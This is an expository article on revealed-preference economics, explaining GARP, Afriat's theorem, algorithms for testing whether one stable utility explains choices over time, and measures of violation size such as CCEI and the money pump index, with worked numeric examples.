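# Revealed-preference tests of whether one stable utility explains choices over time

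## What does it mean for one utility to explain a series of choices?

Revealed preference is a branch of economics that infers people's preferences from their choices. Paul Samuelson founded it in 1938 as a theory of consumer demand. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another cost no more, the shopper must like the first at least as well. A contradiction between such inferences requires at least two purchases, and a revealed-preference test checks a series of purchases for contradictions. If there is one, no single utility function (a fixed rule that gives each option a number, higher for options the chooser prefers) could have produced the whole series.

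The test is especially interesting when the choices were made at different times, because economists often assume that tastes stay the same while prices and incomes change. The test checks that assumption against spending records without requiring a guess at the formula for those tastes. Researchers have recently run it on language models as well. The test is fairly easy to run, but it is harder to decide whether a failure shows that the chooser's objective changed and whether a pass shows that it stayed the same.

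### Bundles, budgets and utility

The data are a list of observations. Each observation records the prices of the goods at some moment and the bundle the chooser took, which is a list of quantities, one for each good. If p is the list of prices and x is the bundle, then the bundle's cost is p·x, the sum of each quantity times its price. The budget set contains every bundle that costs no more than the chooser's income at those prices.

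A utility function rationalizes the dataset if every chosen bundle maximizes that function over the budget set it was chosen from. The same function must apply to every observation, even when prices and income change. Ties are allowed, since a chosen bundle only needs to have at least as much utility as every other affordable bundle.

If ties are allowed, a constant utility function rationalizes every possible dataset, because a chooser who is indifferent between all bundles may pick any of them (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). The theory therefore needs a condition that excludes this case. The usual one is local nonsatiation, which means that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is another that the chooser likes better. "More is always better" implies local nonsatiation but is a much stronger assumption, because local nonsatiation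 doesn't specify the direction in which the better bundle lies.

If every bundle has a better one close by, the chooser must spend its whole income, because otherwise it could have afforded a better bundle. *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003) uses this to calculate income as p·x, so a record of prices and quantities is enough. Any bundle that cost strictly less than the chosen one must also be strictly worse, and contradictions between choices arise from these strict rankings.

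### Two purchases that no single utility fits

Suppose a chooser has an income of 10 to spend on two goods in each of two periods. In period 1 the prices are (1, 2) and the chooser buys (2, 4), meaning two units of the first good and four of the second. In period 2 the prices are (2, 1) and the chooser buys (4, 2).

| | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Period 1, prices (1, 2) | 10 (bought) | 8 |
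| Period 2, prices (2, 1) | 8 | 10 (bought) |

In period 1 the chooser had 10 to spend and chose (2, 4), although (4, 2) cost only 8. Adding half a unit of each good to (4, 2) would have raised the cost to only 9.50, so every bundle close to (4, 2) was also affordable. By local nonsatiation, one of those bundles is better than (4, 2), and (2, 4) was chosen over it. Any utility function that rationalizes the data must therefore rank (2, 4) strictly above (4, 2). The same reasoning at period 2 prices requires it to rank (4, 2) strictly above (2, 4), so no such function exists.

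A utility function can explain either purchase alone, and the problem arises only when one function has to explain both. The function x₁^0.2 · x₂^0.8 describes a chooser who always spends a fifth of its income on the first good and the rest on the second, which at period 1 prices buys exactly (2, 4). Swapping the exponents gives exactly (4, 2) at period 2 prices.

The contradiction depends on two conditions that real data don't always meet. One is that goods can be bought in small enough amounts. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a shopper who can buy only whole units, and who buys one unit of the first good at prices (3, 2) and one unit of the second at prices (2, 3). The other good was cheaper each time, which looks like the same contradiction. Yet a shopper who cares only about the total number of units could sensibly make both choices, because the 1 saved by buying the cheaper good would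 be too little to buy another unit. If leftover money had some other use, even on a finely divisible good that the records omit, this shopper would have bought the cheaper unit both times.

The other condition is that the records cover everything relevant. Suppose the chooser in the base example also bought an unrecorded third good at a price of 1, none in period 1 and three units in period 2. The full period 2 bundle would then have cost 11 in period 1, more than the chooser spent, so the contradiction would disappear. More generally, Hal Varian proved in 1988 that if all the prices or all the quantities of one good are missing, they can always be filled in so that the data pass (Crawford and De Rock, 2013, *Empirical Revealed Preference*).

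### WARP, SARP and GARP

With more observations, a contradiction can run through several bundles. A chosen bundle is directly revealed preferred to every other bundle that was affordable when it was chosen, and strictly so if the other bundle cost less. If x is directly revealed preferred to y, and y to z, then x is indirectly revealed preferred to z, and the same holds for longer chains. "Revealed preferred" without a qualifier covers both the direct and indirect cases.

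Samuelson's original condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), looks only at pairs. If x is directly revealed preferred to a different bundle y, then y must never be directly revealed preferred to x. The base example breaks it. But consider a shopper with 2 to spend each week on tea, coffee and cocoa:

| | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Price of cocoa | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
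| Week 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | one unit of tea |
| Week 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | one unit of coffee |
| Week 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | one unit of cocoa |

A shopper bought tea in week 1 when coffee was cheaper, coffee in week 2 when cocoa was cheaper, and cocoa in week 3 when tea was cheaper. These purchases satisfy WARP. No two weeks conflict, since the third drink was always too expensive to buy. For example, a unit of tea cost 3 when the shopper bought coffee. But no utility function can explain all three purchases, because it would have to rank tea above coffee, coffee above cocoa, and cocoa above tea.

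According to Fostel and colleagues, Samuelson had thought that WARP was enough to recover a utility function. It was not, and in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker introduced the strong axiom (SARP), which rules out cycles of any length. Dziewulski and colleagues cite proofs that, with only two goods, any dataset free of pairwise conflicts is also free of longer ones (counting a conflict only when at least one side of it is strict). With three goods, choices can form a longer cycle without any pairwise conflict, as the drinks example shows.

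Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed that the economist sees the consumer's entire demand function, meaning what the consumer would buy at every possible combination of prices and income. Nobody has such data. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, credit Sydney Afriat with adapting the theory to a finite list of purchases. He did this in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964), which appeared in a journal in 1967. Afriat relaxed SARP slightly and called the result cyclical consistency. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, gave it the name used today, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

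GARP relaxes SARP by allowing cycles of revealed preferences, as long as no preference in the cycle is strict. Suppose both goods cost 1, income is 10, and the chooser buys (4, 6) on Monday and (6, 4) on Tuesday. Each bundle was affordable when the chooser bought the other, so the choices violate SARP. They satisfy GARP because neither bundle was cheaper than the other, and the chooser may be indifferent between them, as it would be if it cared only about the total number of units. SARP suits a chooser that has exactly one best bundle in every budget set, but GARP is the right condition if the chooser may have ties, because the different choice on Tuesday is then no evidence that its tastes changed.

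In terms of prices, GARP is simple to check. If x is revealed preferred to y, directly or through a chain, then x must not have been strictly cheaper than y when the chooser bought y. A chooser that maximizes one locally nonsatiated utility function always obeys this rule, because a violation would create a cycle of revealed preferences with a strict link. Each link means that one bundle has at least as much utility as the next, and a strict link means that it has more, so a bundle in the cycle would need more utility than itself. Afriat's theorem proves the converse, that some utility function rationalizes any data that obey GARP.

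### Three hypotheses

A "period" need not contain just one purchase. It may be a year of weekly shopping or a laboratory session with fifty budgets. Once each period holds several choices, "a utility function explains the data" can mean three different things:

1. Separate utilities: each period has some utility function that rationalizes the choices made in it, possibly a different function each time.
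2. Shared utility: one function rationalizes the choices of all the periods together.
3. Actual objective: the chooser really has that function as its objective, and picks bundles because they score highly on it.

Checking the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) within each period tests whether each period's choices can be explained by a utility of their own. The pooled test checks GARP once on the combined choices from two or more periods, which tests whether they share a utility. In the base example, each period has a single purchase that used up the budget, so a separate utility trivially explains each period, but the pooled test fails.

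Crawford and De Rock describe the test on one consumer's purchases over time as a check for the "existence and stability" of well-behaved preferences. Existence has to be checked first, within each period. If the choices within a single period violate GARP, the pooled data must violate it too, but that failure is no evidence that preferences changed between periods, because no well-behaved utility function explains that period's choices in the first place. A pooled failure is evidence about stability only if every period passes on its own.

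A failed test doesn't show how widespread the inconsistency is. Economists face the same problem when they pool purchases by different people to see whether one utility function could fit everyone. Crawford and De Rock recount how Gross ran such a test in 1995 on one 1976 wave of an American household survey and concluded that the people in it did not share a utility function. But a single person with sufficiently unusual tastes can produce that result, even if one function would fit everyone else. Dean and Martin (2010) therefore searched for the largest subset of the data that one function can rationalize, and Crawford and Pendakur (2013) for the smallest number of functions that would cover everybody. The same reasoning applies to periods. One odd year can make a pooled test on twenty years fail, so it is useful to find out which years fit together.

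When the data pass, neither check identifies the chooser's actual objective. For example, a chooser facing the prices and incomes of the base example might buy (4, 3) in period 1 and (3, 4) in period 2. Each bundle would have cost 11 at the other period's prices, so neither is revealed preferred to the other and the pooled test passes. One utility function that fits both choices is the smaller of x₁ + 2x₂ and 2x₁ + x₂, which can't exceed 10 on either budget and equals 10 at both purchases. But a chooser whose utility changed from x₁^0.4 · x₂^0.6 in period 1 to x₁^0.6 · x₂^0.4 in period 2 would make the same purchases, so the data can't show whether the objective changed.

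The choices don't show which of the two bundles the chooser likes better. Fostel and colleagues warn against "imputing too much meaning" to a utility function constructed from choices. They prove that if none of the chosen bundles was affordable when the chooser picked a different one, as here, then every possible ranking of those bundles fits some utility function that explains the choices.

More choice data would narrow down the ranking, but it cannot by itself establish that the ranking matches what the person wants. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, distinguish behavioural preferences, which are whatever ranking the choices maximize, from mental preferences, which are the chooser's own attitudes to the options. Standard economics assumes that the two coincide. In one of their examples, someone receives the files of two candidates,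 A and B, stacked alphabetically, and chooses A. An observer would infer a preference for candidate A, but the person ignored the contents and took the top file. In a more extreme example, a person has a clear idea of what would make them happy but, through some fault or a bad rule of thumb, always does what makes them least happy. Their choices are perfectly rationalizable, but by a ranking that is the exact reverse of what they want.

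## How does Afriat's theorem decide whether such a utility exists?

The argument about cycles showed that no locally nonsatiated utility function can explain purchases that violate GARP. The converse is harder to prove because there are infinitely many functions to try. Afriat's proof avoids that search by constructing a suitable function from any finite list of purchases that satisfies GARP.

### The four conditions

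Take a list of observations, where pₜ stands for the prices at observation t and xₜ for the bundle bought then. (The symbols x₁ and x₂ still mean the quantities of the first and second good.) In the version that Fostel and colleagues prove, the theorem is an equivalence between four conditions, so a dataset meets either all of them or none:

1. Some locally nonsatiated utility function rationalizes the data.
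2. The data satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each per observation, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of observations s and t.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the data.

A continuous utility function has no jumps, and a strictly increasing one rises whenever the chooser gets more of any good. Concavity, a general form of diminishing returns, means that a bundle halfway between any two others has at least the average of their utilities.

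The third condition is the set of Afriat inequalities. The term pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more bundle xₛ would have cost than the purchased bundle xₜ at the prices of observation t. It is negative if xₛ was cheaper. The prices and bundles are known, so the only unknowns are the u's and λ's, and the inequalities are linear in them. The test therefore requires finding two numbers per observation instead of searching through all possible functions.

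The inequalities don't include the dates of the purchases, so a researcher could shuffle the purchases into any order and get the same answer. Time enters only through the requirement that a single utility function explain every observation. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat’s Theorem and Samuelson’s ‘Eternal Darkness’*, describe this as a preference that is "unchanging across observations".

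### What the numbers mean

The number uₜ is the utility of the bundle xₜ, and λₜ is the marginal utility of income at observation t, meaning the utility of having slightly more to spend, per unit of money. Demuynck and Hjertstrand show where the inequalities come from by supposing that the data came from a smooth, concave utility function U. A concave function never rises above its tangent at any point, so

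U(xₛ) − U(xₜ) ≤ ∇U(xₜ)·(xₛ − xₜ),

where ∇U(xₜ) lists the marginal utility of each good at xₜ. If the chooser buys some of every good and has spent its money as well as possible, the last unit of money brings the same utility whichever good it goes on. Each good's marginal utility is then λₜ times its price. Putting λₜpₜ in place of ∇U(xₜ) gives the Afriat inequality. In words, a move from xₜ to xₛ can raise utility by no more than its extra cost, valued at λₜ per unit of money.

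The λ's can differ between observations even though the utility function stays the same. Suppose a chooser buys (4, 3) at prices (1, 2) with an income of 10, and later buys (4, 1) at prices (2, 1) with an income of 9. The second bundle would have cost 4 less than the first at the first prices, and the first bundle would have cost 2 more than the second at the second prices. If both λ's were 1, the inequalities would be u₂ ≤ u₁ − 4 and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 2, which no numbers satisfy. Raising λ₂ to 2 changes the second inequality to u₁ ≤ u₂ + 4, and u₁ = 4 and u₂ = 0 then satisfy both. The chooser was worse off at the second purchase, so extra money was worth more to it, even if its tastes hadn't changed.

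No choice of λ's can rescue the base example, in which each bundle would have cost 2 less than the one the chooser bought at the time. The inequalities are

u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂.

Adding them cancels the u's and leaves 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is false for any positive λ's.

The same addition shows that the Afriat inequalities have no solution if the data violate GARP. Adding the inequalities for each link in the violating cycle cancels the u's, so the sum of the extra costs, each multiplied by its λ, must be at least zero. But every extra cost in the cycle is zero or negative, and the strict link makes at least one negative, so the sum is negative.

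### Building a utility from the numbers

Suppose now that someone has found u's and λ's that satisfy the inequalities. Afriat's utility function is

U(x) = the minimum over t of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ).

Each observation t contributes one linear function, which equals uₜ at the purchased bundle and increases with the cost of a bundle x at that observation's prices. The utility of x is the lowest value these functions take at x. Because the functions are linear and strictly increasing, their minimum is continuous, strictly increasing and concave.

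Two short steps show that this function rationalizes the data:

- The utility of xₜ is exactly uₜ. The linear function for observation t gives uₜ there, and by the Afriat inequalities none of the others gives less.
- If a bundle x was affordable at observation t, then pₜ·(x − xₜ) is zero or negative. The linear function for t is therefore at most uₜ at x, and the minimum can't be higher.

So no affordable bundle gives higher utility than the one the chooser bought, which proves that the third condition implies the fourth. The fourth implies the first because a strictly increasing function is locally nonsatiated.

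For a concrete case, take the earlier purchases of (4, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 4) at prices (2, 1), where both extra costs are 1. Setting every u and every λ to 1 turns both inequalities into 1 ≤ 1 + 1. The formula then gives

U(x) = min(x₁ + 2x₂, 2x₁ + x₂) − 9.

This is the utility already given for these purchases, lowered by 9, so both purchased bundles now have a utility of 1.

The function is crude because it can leave several bundles tied for best. Spending everything on the first good buys the bundle (10, 0), which also costs 10 at the first prices and also has utility 1, so a chooser with this utility would be indifferent between it and (4, 3). If the data satisfy SARP, as these do, there is also a utility function that fits them and has a single best bundle in every budget set. Dziewulski and colleagues describe how to obtain one by subtracting from each linear function a small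 penalty that grows with the distance from the purchased bundle. If the penalty is small enough, the utility still fits the data, and no bundles tie for best.

### From GARP to the numbers

The remaining step, and the hard part of the theorem, is to prove that GARP guarantees a solution to the inequalities. An example from Polisson and Renou with three purchases helps in following the argument. The table gives the cost of each bundle at each set of prices.

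| | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices (1, 2) | 6 (bought) | 6 | 4 |
| Prices (2, 2) | 10 | 8 (bought) | 6 |
| Prices (2, 1) | 9 | 6 | 5 (bought) |

The easier case is a dataset with no cycles of revealed preference, not even the ties that GARP allows. Fostel and colleagues point out that it must contain at least one purchase that cost strictly less than every other chosen bundle would have cost at the time. Otherwise one could start from any purchase, move to another bundle that was no more expensive at the time, and repeat. Because the number of purchases is finite, this path would eventually revisit a bundle, completing a cycle.

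In the table, (2, 1) is such a purchase, since it cost 5 when the others cost 6 and 9. Set it aside. Of the remaining two, (2, 2) cost 8 when (4, 1) cost 10, so set that aside as well. Now assign the numbers in the opposite order:

1. Give (4, 1) a u of 0 and a λ of 1. Any starting values would do.
2. The u of (2, 2) can be at most 0 + 1 × (6 − 6) = 0, so take −1. Its λ must be large enough that 0 ≤ −1 + λ × 2, and 1 is enough.
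3. The u of (2, 1) can be at most −2 because of (4, 1), and at most −3 because of (2, 2), so take −3. Its λ must satisfy 0 ≤ −3 + λ × 4 and −1 ≤ −3 + λ × 1, and 2 is enough.

These numbers satisfy all the inequalities. The procedure can always continue because each new u only has to be low enough and each new λ only has to be large enough. A large enough λ always exists because, at the new bundle's prices, every bundle already on the list costs strictly more than the new one.

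That last step can fail if a bundle on the list cost exactly as much as the new one, because λ is then multiplied by zero and raising it has no effect. According to Fostel and colleagues, Afriat's own proof was correct only for data without such ties, and Erwin Diewert (1973) and Varian (1982) later gave complete proofs.

Dziewulski and colleagues handle ties by sorting the purchases into layers. A bundle's layer depends on the longest chain of bundles above it in which each is revealed preferred to the next but not vice versa. All bundles in a layer receive the same u, low enough to satisfy the inequalities from the layers above, and their λ's then rise as far as necessary. The inequalities could still fail only if some bundle was strictly cheaper than another in the same layer when the chooser bought the other one. GARP rules this out, because the cheaper bundle would then belong in a lower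 layer.

### When comparing pairs is not enough

The Afriat inequalities also have no solution when the only cycle is a longer one, as in the tea, coffee and cocoa example. In the next example, the chooser buys two goods at a time and spends 4 on each occasion.

| | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices (1, 2, 3) | 4 (bought) | 3 | 5 |
| Prices (3, 1, 2) | 5 | 4 (bought) | 3 |
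| Prices (2, 3, 1) | 3 | 5 | 4 (bought) |

The first bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. No two purchases contradict each other directly, because in each pair the preferred bundle would have cost 5 when the other was bought, and the budget was 4. The three Afriat inequalities around the cycle are u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁, u₃ ≤ u₂ − λ₂ and u₁ ≤ u₃ − λ₃. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃), which is impossible because each λ must be positive.

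A single utility can explain any two of the three purchases. If the purchases were made in three successive years, the failure would therefore give no reason to blame one year over the others.

With two goods, pairwise checks are always enough, as Rose proved for SARP in 1958 and Banerjee and Murphy for GARP in 2006. In *Transitivity of preferences*, Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock work out when pairwise checks also suffice with more goods. Their condition uses each list of prices divided by the amount the chooser spent, so that every budget becomes 1. Pairwise checks suffice for SARP, whatever the chooser buys, exactly when, for any three of these lists, some weighted average of two of them is either at least as high as the third for every good or at most as high for every good.

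To see why this blocks a longer cycle, suppose purchase A is revealed preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, and that A's prices are no higher than an average of B's and C's. C's bundle was affordable at B's prices, because B is revealed preferred to C, and also at its own prices. It was therefore affordable at any average of the two, and so at A's prices. A is then revealed preferred to C, while C is revealed preferred to A, so the pair A and C already conflict.

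The prices in the table don't meet the condition. In the first list, the first good costs 1 and the third costs 3. In any average of the second and third lists, the first good costs more (at least 2) and the third costs less (at most 2). The other two comparisons fail in the same way.

Since the condition involves only prices and spending, a researcher can check it before seeing any choices. With many goods, it can hold because prices move together. If food prices all change in proportion to one another, and non-food prices do the same among themselves, then food and everything else behave like two goods, and pairwise checks are enough. Cherchye and colleagues extend the result to GARP for consumers who buy some of every good.

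### Running the test

A dataset of n purchases can contain an enormous number of possible cycles, far too many to inspect individually. Varian's 1982 procedure avoids listing them:

1. Compute the cost of every bundle at every observation's prices, as in the tables above. The cost of the purchased bundle is on the diagonal.
2. For each row, mark every bundle that cost no more than the purchased one. A mark in row t and column s means that xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ.
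3. Fill in the indirect preferences with Warshall's method. Take each observation k in turn and go through all pairs t and s. If t has a mark for k, and k has a mark for s, give t a mark for s. Once every k has had its turn, the marks cover chains of every length.
4. For every mark from t to s, check whether xₜ would have cost strictly less than xₛ at the prices of observation s. If that happens even once, the data violate GARP. If it never happens, they satisfy it.

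In the three-good example, step 2 marks the second bundle in row 1, the third in row 2 and the first in row 3. In step 3, k = 1 adds a mark from the third purchase to the second, k = 2 adds one from the first to the third, and k = 3 adds one from the second to the first. Step 4 finds a violation at the mark from the second to the first. The second bundle is revealed preferred to the first through a chain, but the chooser spent 4 on the first bundle when the second cost 3.

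Step 3 takes the most time. It has three nested loops, so its running time grows with n³, and doubling the number of purchases makes it take about eight times as long. The test is still practical for a laboratory session with fifty budgets, which needs roughly 125,000 simple operations.

Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma, in *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, reduced the work of testing GARP to the order of n². They draw an arrow from one purchase to another when the first is directly revealed preferred to the second. They then divide the purchases into the largest possible groups in which every purchase can be reached from every other by following arrows. The data violate GARP exactly when an arrow inside a group represents a strict preference, because every arrow inside a group lies on a cycle and every cycle lies within a single group. They also proved that no method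 can do better than the order of n log n.

One can also check the Afriat inequalities with a linear programming solver, which finds numbers that satisfy a set of linear constraints. Solvers can't handle the strict requirement that each λ be above zero, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) explains that requiring each λ to be at least 1 is enough, because multiplying all the u's and λ's by the same positive number leaves the inequalities intact. This method is slower than checking GARP, but if the solver finds a solution, it also gives a utility function.

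Demuynck and Hjertstrand recommend a variant without the λ's, which they call the Varian inequalities. It assigns one number to each purchase. The number for xₜ must be at least as high as the number for xₛ if xₛ was affordable at t, and strictly higher if xₛ cost less than xₜ at the prices at t. They rewrite these conditions with variables that can only be 0 or 1. The rewritten problem takes longer to solve, but it stays linear even when some prices or quantities are missing from the records and must be solved for too.

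### Why the data can't reveal a failure of concavity

The theorem's first condition allows utilities with jumps, goods that the chooser dislikes, and a taste for extremes, while the fourth rules out all three. Since the two conditions are equivalent, any finite set of purchases that fits a utility with any of these features also fits one with none of them.

A chooser whose utility is max(x₁, x₂), the larger of the two quantities, dislikes mixtures. It gets a utility of 5 from (5, 5) but 10 from (10, 0), so its utility isn't concave. A chooser with the concave utility x₁ + x₂ doesn't care about the mixture. As long as the two prices differ, both choosers spend everything on the cheaper good, so they make identical purchases on every budget. If a chooser switched from one utility to the other halfway through the records, the switch would be undetectable from the purchases.

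Samuelson noticed in 1950 that consumers never buy at points where their preferences have the wrong curvature, and wrote that such points are "shrouded in eternal darkness". Polisson and Renou say the result holds because purchases reveal only a ranking. In their example, the chooser spent 8 on the bundle (2, 2) when (3, 1) also cost 8, so the utility must rank (2, 2) at least as high as (3, 1). If the utility is concave, it must also give (3, 1), which lies halfway between (4, 1) and (2, 1), at least the average of their utilities. The gain in utility from (2, 2) to (4, 1) therefore can't be larger than the gain from (2, 1) to (2, 2).

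Suppose the chooser's real utilities for (2, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 1) were 0, 1 and 10. The jump from 1 to 10 is much too large for a concave function, but the numbers 0, 1 and 2 represent the same ranking and satisfy the condition. With finitely many bundles, one can always shrink the upper steps enough to satisfy it.

An analyst loses that freedom in some other settings, such as expected utility theory, where people choose between gambles and the sizes of the steps affect their choices. Polisson and Renou note that concavity then becomes a real restriction. The shape of the budget also matters. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) shows that GARP is still enough for a preference that never favours extremes over mixtures, provided that any mixture of two unaffordable bundles is also unaffordable. Ordinary budgets and budgets with bulk discounts meet this condition. With other curved budgets,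 purchases can reveal a taste for extremes.

Even choices from ordinary budgets can test whether the utility is smooth. If a chooser buys (3, 3) at prices (1, 2) and again at prices (2, 1), the data satisfy GARP, but any utility that fits must have a kink at (3, 3). A smooth utility would have a single ratio of marginal utilities there, which can't equal both price ratios.

Reny (2014), in *A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior*, extends the theorem to infinite datasets, such as a complete record of what a consumer would buy at all prices and incomes. GARP still guarantees a strictly increasing utility. That utility may have to be non-concave, but it can always be chosen so that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. If no such utility fits a consumer's choices across all possible budgets, then the choices from some finite set of budgets violate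 GARP. The theorem doesn't identify those budgets, and a researcher with a fixed set of records may not have them.

### Many utilities fit whenever one does

If one utility function fits the data, so do others. A trivial reason is that doubling all the utilities, or replacing them with any other numbers in the same order, changes no choice. Krishnamurthy applies Afriat's theorem to radars, treating the signals that reach a radar as prices and its responses as bundles. Because only the order of the utilities affects the responses, he argues for reporting the whole set of functions that fit rather than trying to estimate a single best-fitting one.

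The functions in that set can also disagree about what the chooser would do next. Return to the purchases of (4, 3) and (3, 4), and keep both λ's at 1. The inequalities allow u₁ and u₂ to be equal, but they also allow either one to exceed the other by 1. Suppose the chooser next faces prices of 1 for both goods and has 7 to spend:

| u₁ | u₂ | Constructed utility | Predicted purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
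| 1 | 1 | min(x₁ + 2x₂ − 9, 2x₁ + x₂ − 9) | (3.5, 3.5) |
| 1 | 0 | min(x₁ + 2x₂ − 9, 2x₁ + x₂ − 10) | (4, 3) |
| 0 | 1 | min(x₁ + 2x₂ − 10, 2x₁ + x₂ − 9) | (3, 4) |

All three utilities explain both past purchases perfectly. If the chooser then buys (4, 3), only the second utility also explains the new purchase, but the enlarged dataset still satisfies GARP. So a new purchase can refute a particular fitted utility without being evidence of a taste change. To show that no single utility explains the old and new purchases, one has to rule out every utility that fitted the old ones, which is what the pooled GARP check does.

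More data reduces the disagreement. *Preference Identification* (2018) describes a proof that if only one preference explains a consumer's entire demand function, preferences fitted to more and more observations converge to it. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) covers similar results, including some for choices under uncertainty. All of these results assume that one underlying preference generates every observation. They show how well purchases can identify a preference that stays the same, but an economist who doesn't yet know whether it stayed the same can't assume this.

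## How large is a violation, and which changes of taste can the test detect?

The pooled check gives only a pass or a fail. A chooser whose purchases conflict by a few cents fails just like one whose purchases conflict by half their income, and a pass doesn't show whether the budgets made failure possible. Economists therefore measure how far the data are from passing and estimate the test's power, the chance that it rejects a false hypothesis. For the pooled test, the relevant power is the chance of detecting a change of taste.

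### Three measures of a violation

The most common measure is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat introduced in 1973. For a given fraction e, a purchased bundle counts as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost no more than e times what the chooser spent. Lowering e removes comparisons, starting with those where the other bundle cost nearly as much as the chosen one. The CCEI is the largest e, up to 1, that leaves no violation (strictly, the upper limit of such values). A computer can find it by binary search, running the GARP check at each value of e.

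In the base example, the chooser spent 10 each time, and the other bundle would have cost 8. Both comparisons are strict when e is above 0.8. At 0.8 they become ties, which do not violate GARP, so the CCEI is 0.8. In the three-good cycle, the chooser spent 4 each time, and the next bundle in the cycle would have cost 3, so the CCEI is 0.75.

Houtman and Maks (1985) proposed a different measure, the largest share of observations that one utility can rationalize. In the base example, that share is one of the two purchases. In the three-good cycle, it is two of the three, because dropping any one purchase breaks the cycle.

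*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, by Echenique, Lee and Shum, proposes the third measure. It imagines a trader who can deal at both sets of prices. In the base example, the trader buys (2, 4) for 8 at period 2 prices and sells it to the chooser for 10 at period 1 prices, then buys (4, 2) for 8 at period 1 prices and sells it to the chooser for 10 at period 2 prices. The chooser gets the same bundles for the same money, and the trader gains 4. The money pump index is that gain divided by the chooser's total spending of 20, which gives 0.2. For a longer cycle, the gain is the sum of what the chooser would have saved in each period by buying the next bundle in the cycle instead, and the index divides it by total spending in the cycle. The three-good cycle gives 3/12, or 0.25.

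| | CCEI | Houtman–Maks index | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 0.8 | 1/2 | 0.2 |
| Three-good cycle | 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.25 |

A high CCEI or Houtman–Maks index means a mild violation, while a high money pump index means a severe one. So the three-good cycle is more severe than the other violation by the CCEI and the money pump index, but milder by Houtman–Maks.

In both rows, the money pump index equals 1 minus the CCEI only because the links in each cycle are the same size. Suppose the chooser in the base example had bought (0, 5) in period 1 instead of (2, 4). That bundle also costs 10 at period 1 prices, but only 5 at period 2 prices. The CCEI is still 0.8, because removing the weaker link is enough to break the cycle. The money pump index adds up both links, so it rises to 7/20, or 0.35. The CCEI therefore stays the same even though the share of income spent on the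 first good now rises from 0% to 80%, rather than from 20% to 80%.

A dataset usually contains many cycles, so the money pump index must be averaged over them in some way. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example with three purchases and three violating cycles, whose indices are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.2, for a mean of about 0.19. With more purchases, the mean becomes very hard to compute. Echenique and colleagues count about 4 × 10²⁵ potential cycles among 26 purchases, so they and others looked only at short ones. Kader instead samples from small sets of cycles from which all the others can be built, and finds that using only short cycles had introduced little error. The Houtman–Maks index is also hard to compute. No known algorithm is guaranteed to compute it in time that grows only polynomially with the number of purchases, as *Does Anxiety Improve Economic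 Decision-Making?* (2026) points out, although modern solvers are usually fast in practice.

### What a CCEI of 0.8 means

Many empirical papers say that a chooser with a CCEI of 0.8 "wastes" 20% of its income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste presupposes an aim the chooser could have achieved for less money. That aim can't be utility, since no utility function explains the choices. If the aim is to obtain the same bundles, the 20% figure is wrong. In one of his examples, two purchases cost 1 each and the CCEI is 0.8, but buying each bundle at the prices in effect for the other purchase would have cost 1.3 in total instead of 2, a saving of 35%.

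According to Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, a CCEI of 0.8 means that, under at least one utility function, the chooser could not have saved materially more than 20% on any purchase while reaching the same utility. It also means that, under every well-behaved utility function, the chooser could have saved about 20% or more on at least one purchase.

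In the base example, suppose utility is the smaller of x₁ + 2x₂ and 2x₁ + x₂. Both purchased bundles then have a utility of 8. The chooser could have reached that utility each time by spending 8 on equal amounts of the two goods, so it overspent by 20% of its budget on each purchase. With the utility x₁^0.2 · x₂^0.8, the first purchase involves no overspending, but the second involves much more than 20%, because the chooser could have reached the utility of (4, 2) for about 4.35 instead of 10.

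So the 20% refers to the worst single purchase under the most favourable utility. It isn't a share of total income, and it doesn't depend on how many purchases conflict. Echenique shows this with two imaginary shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each make ten purchases with an income of 1. Prices are (1/3, 1) in odd periods and (1/2, 1/2) in even ones. Each shopper has two possible tastes, one that puts 10% of spending on the first good and one that puts 90% on it. Alice has the first taste for nine periods and the second in the tenth, while Bob switches between them every period, yet both have a CCEI of 0.8.

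The Houtman–Maks index does separate them, at 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob. It is less useful for dating a change. Suppose a third shopper faced the same prices and switched permanently from the first taste to the second after period 5. The index would be 0.7, because two of the later purchases also fit the old taste. But all the later purchases and two of the earlier ones also form a consistent set of seven, and the index does not distinguish between the two sets.

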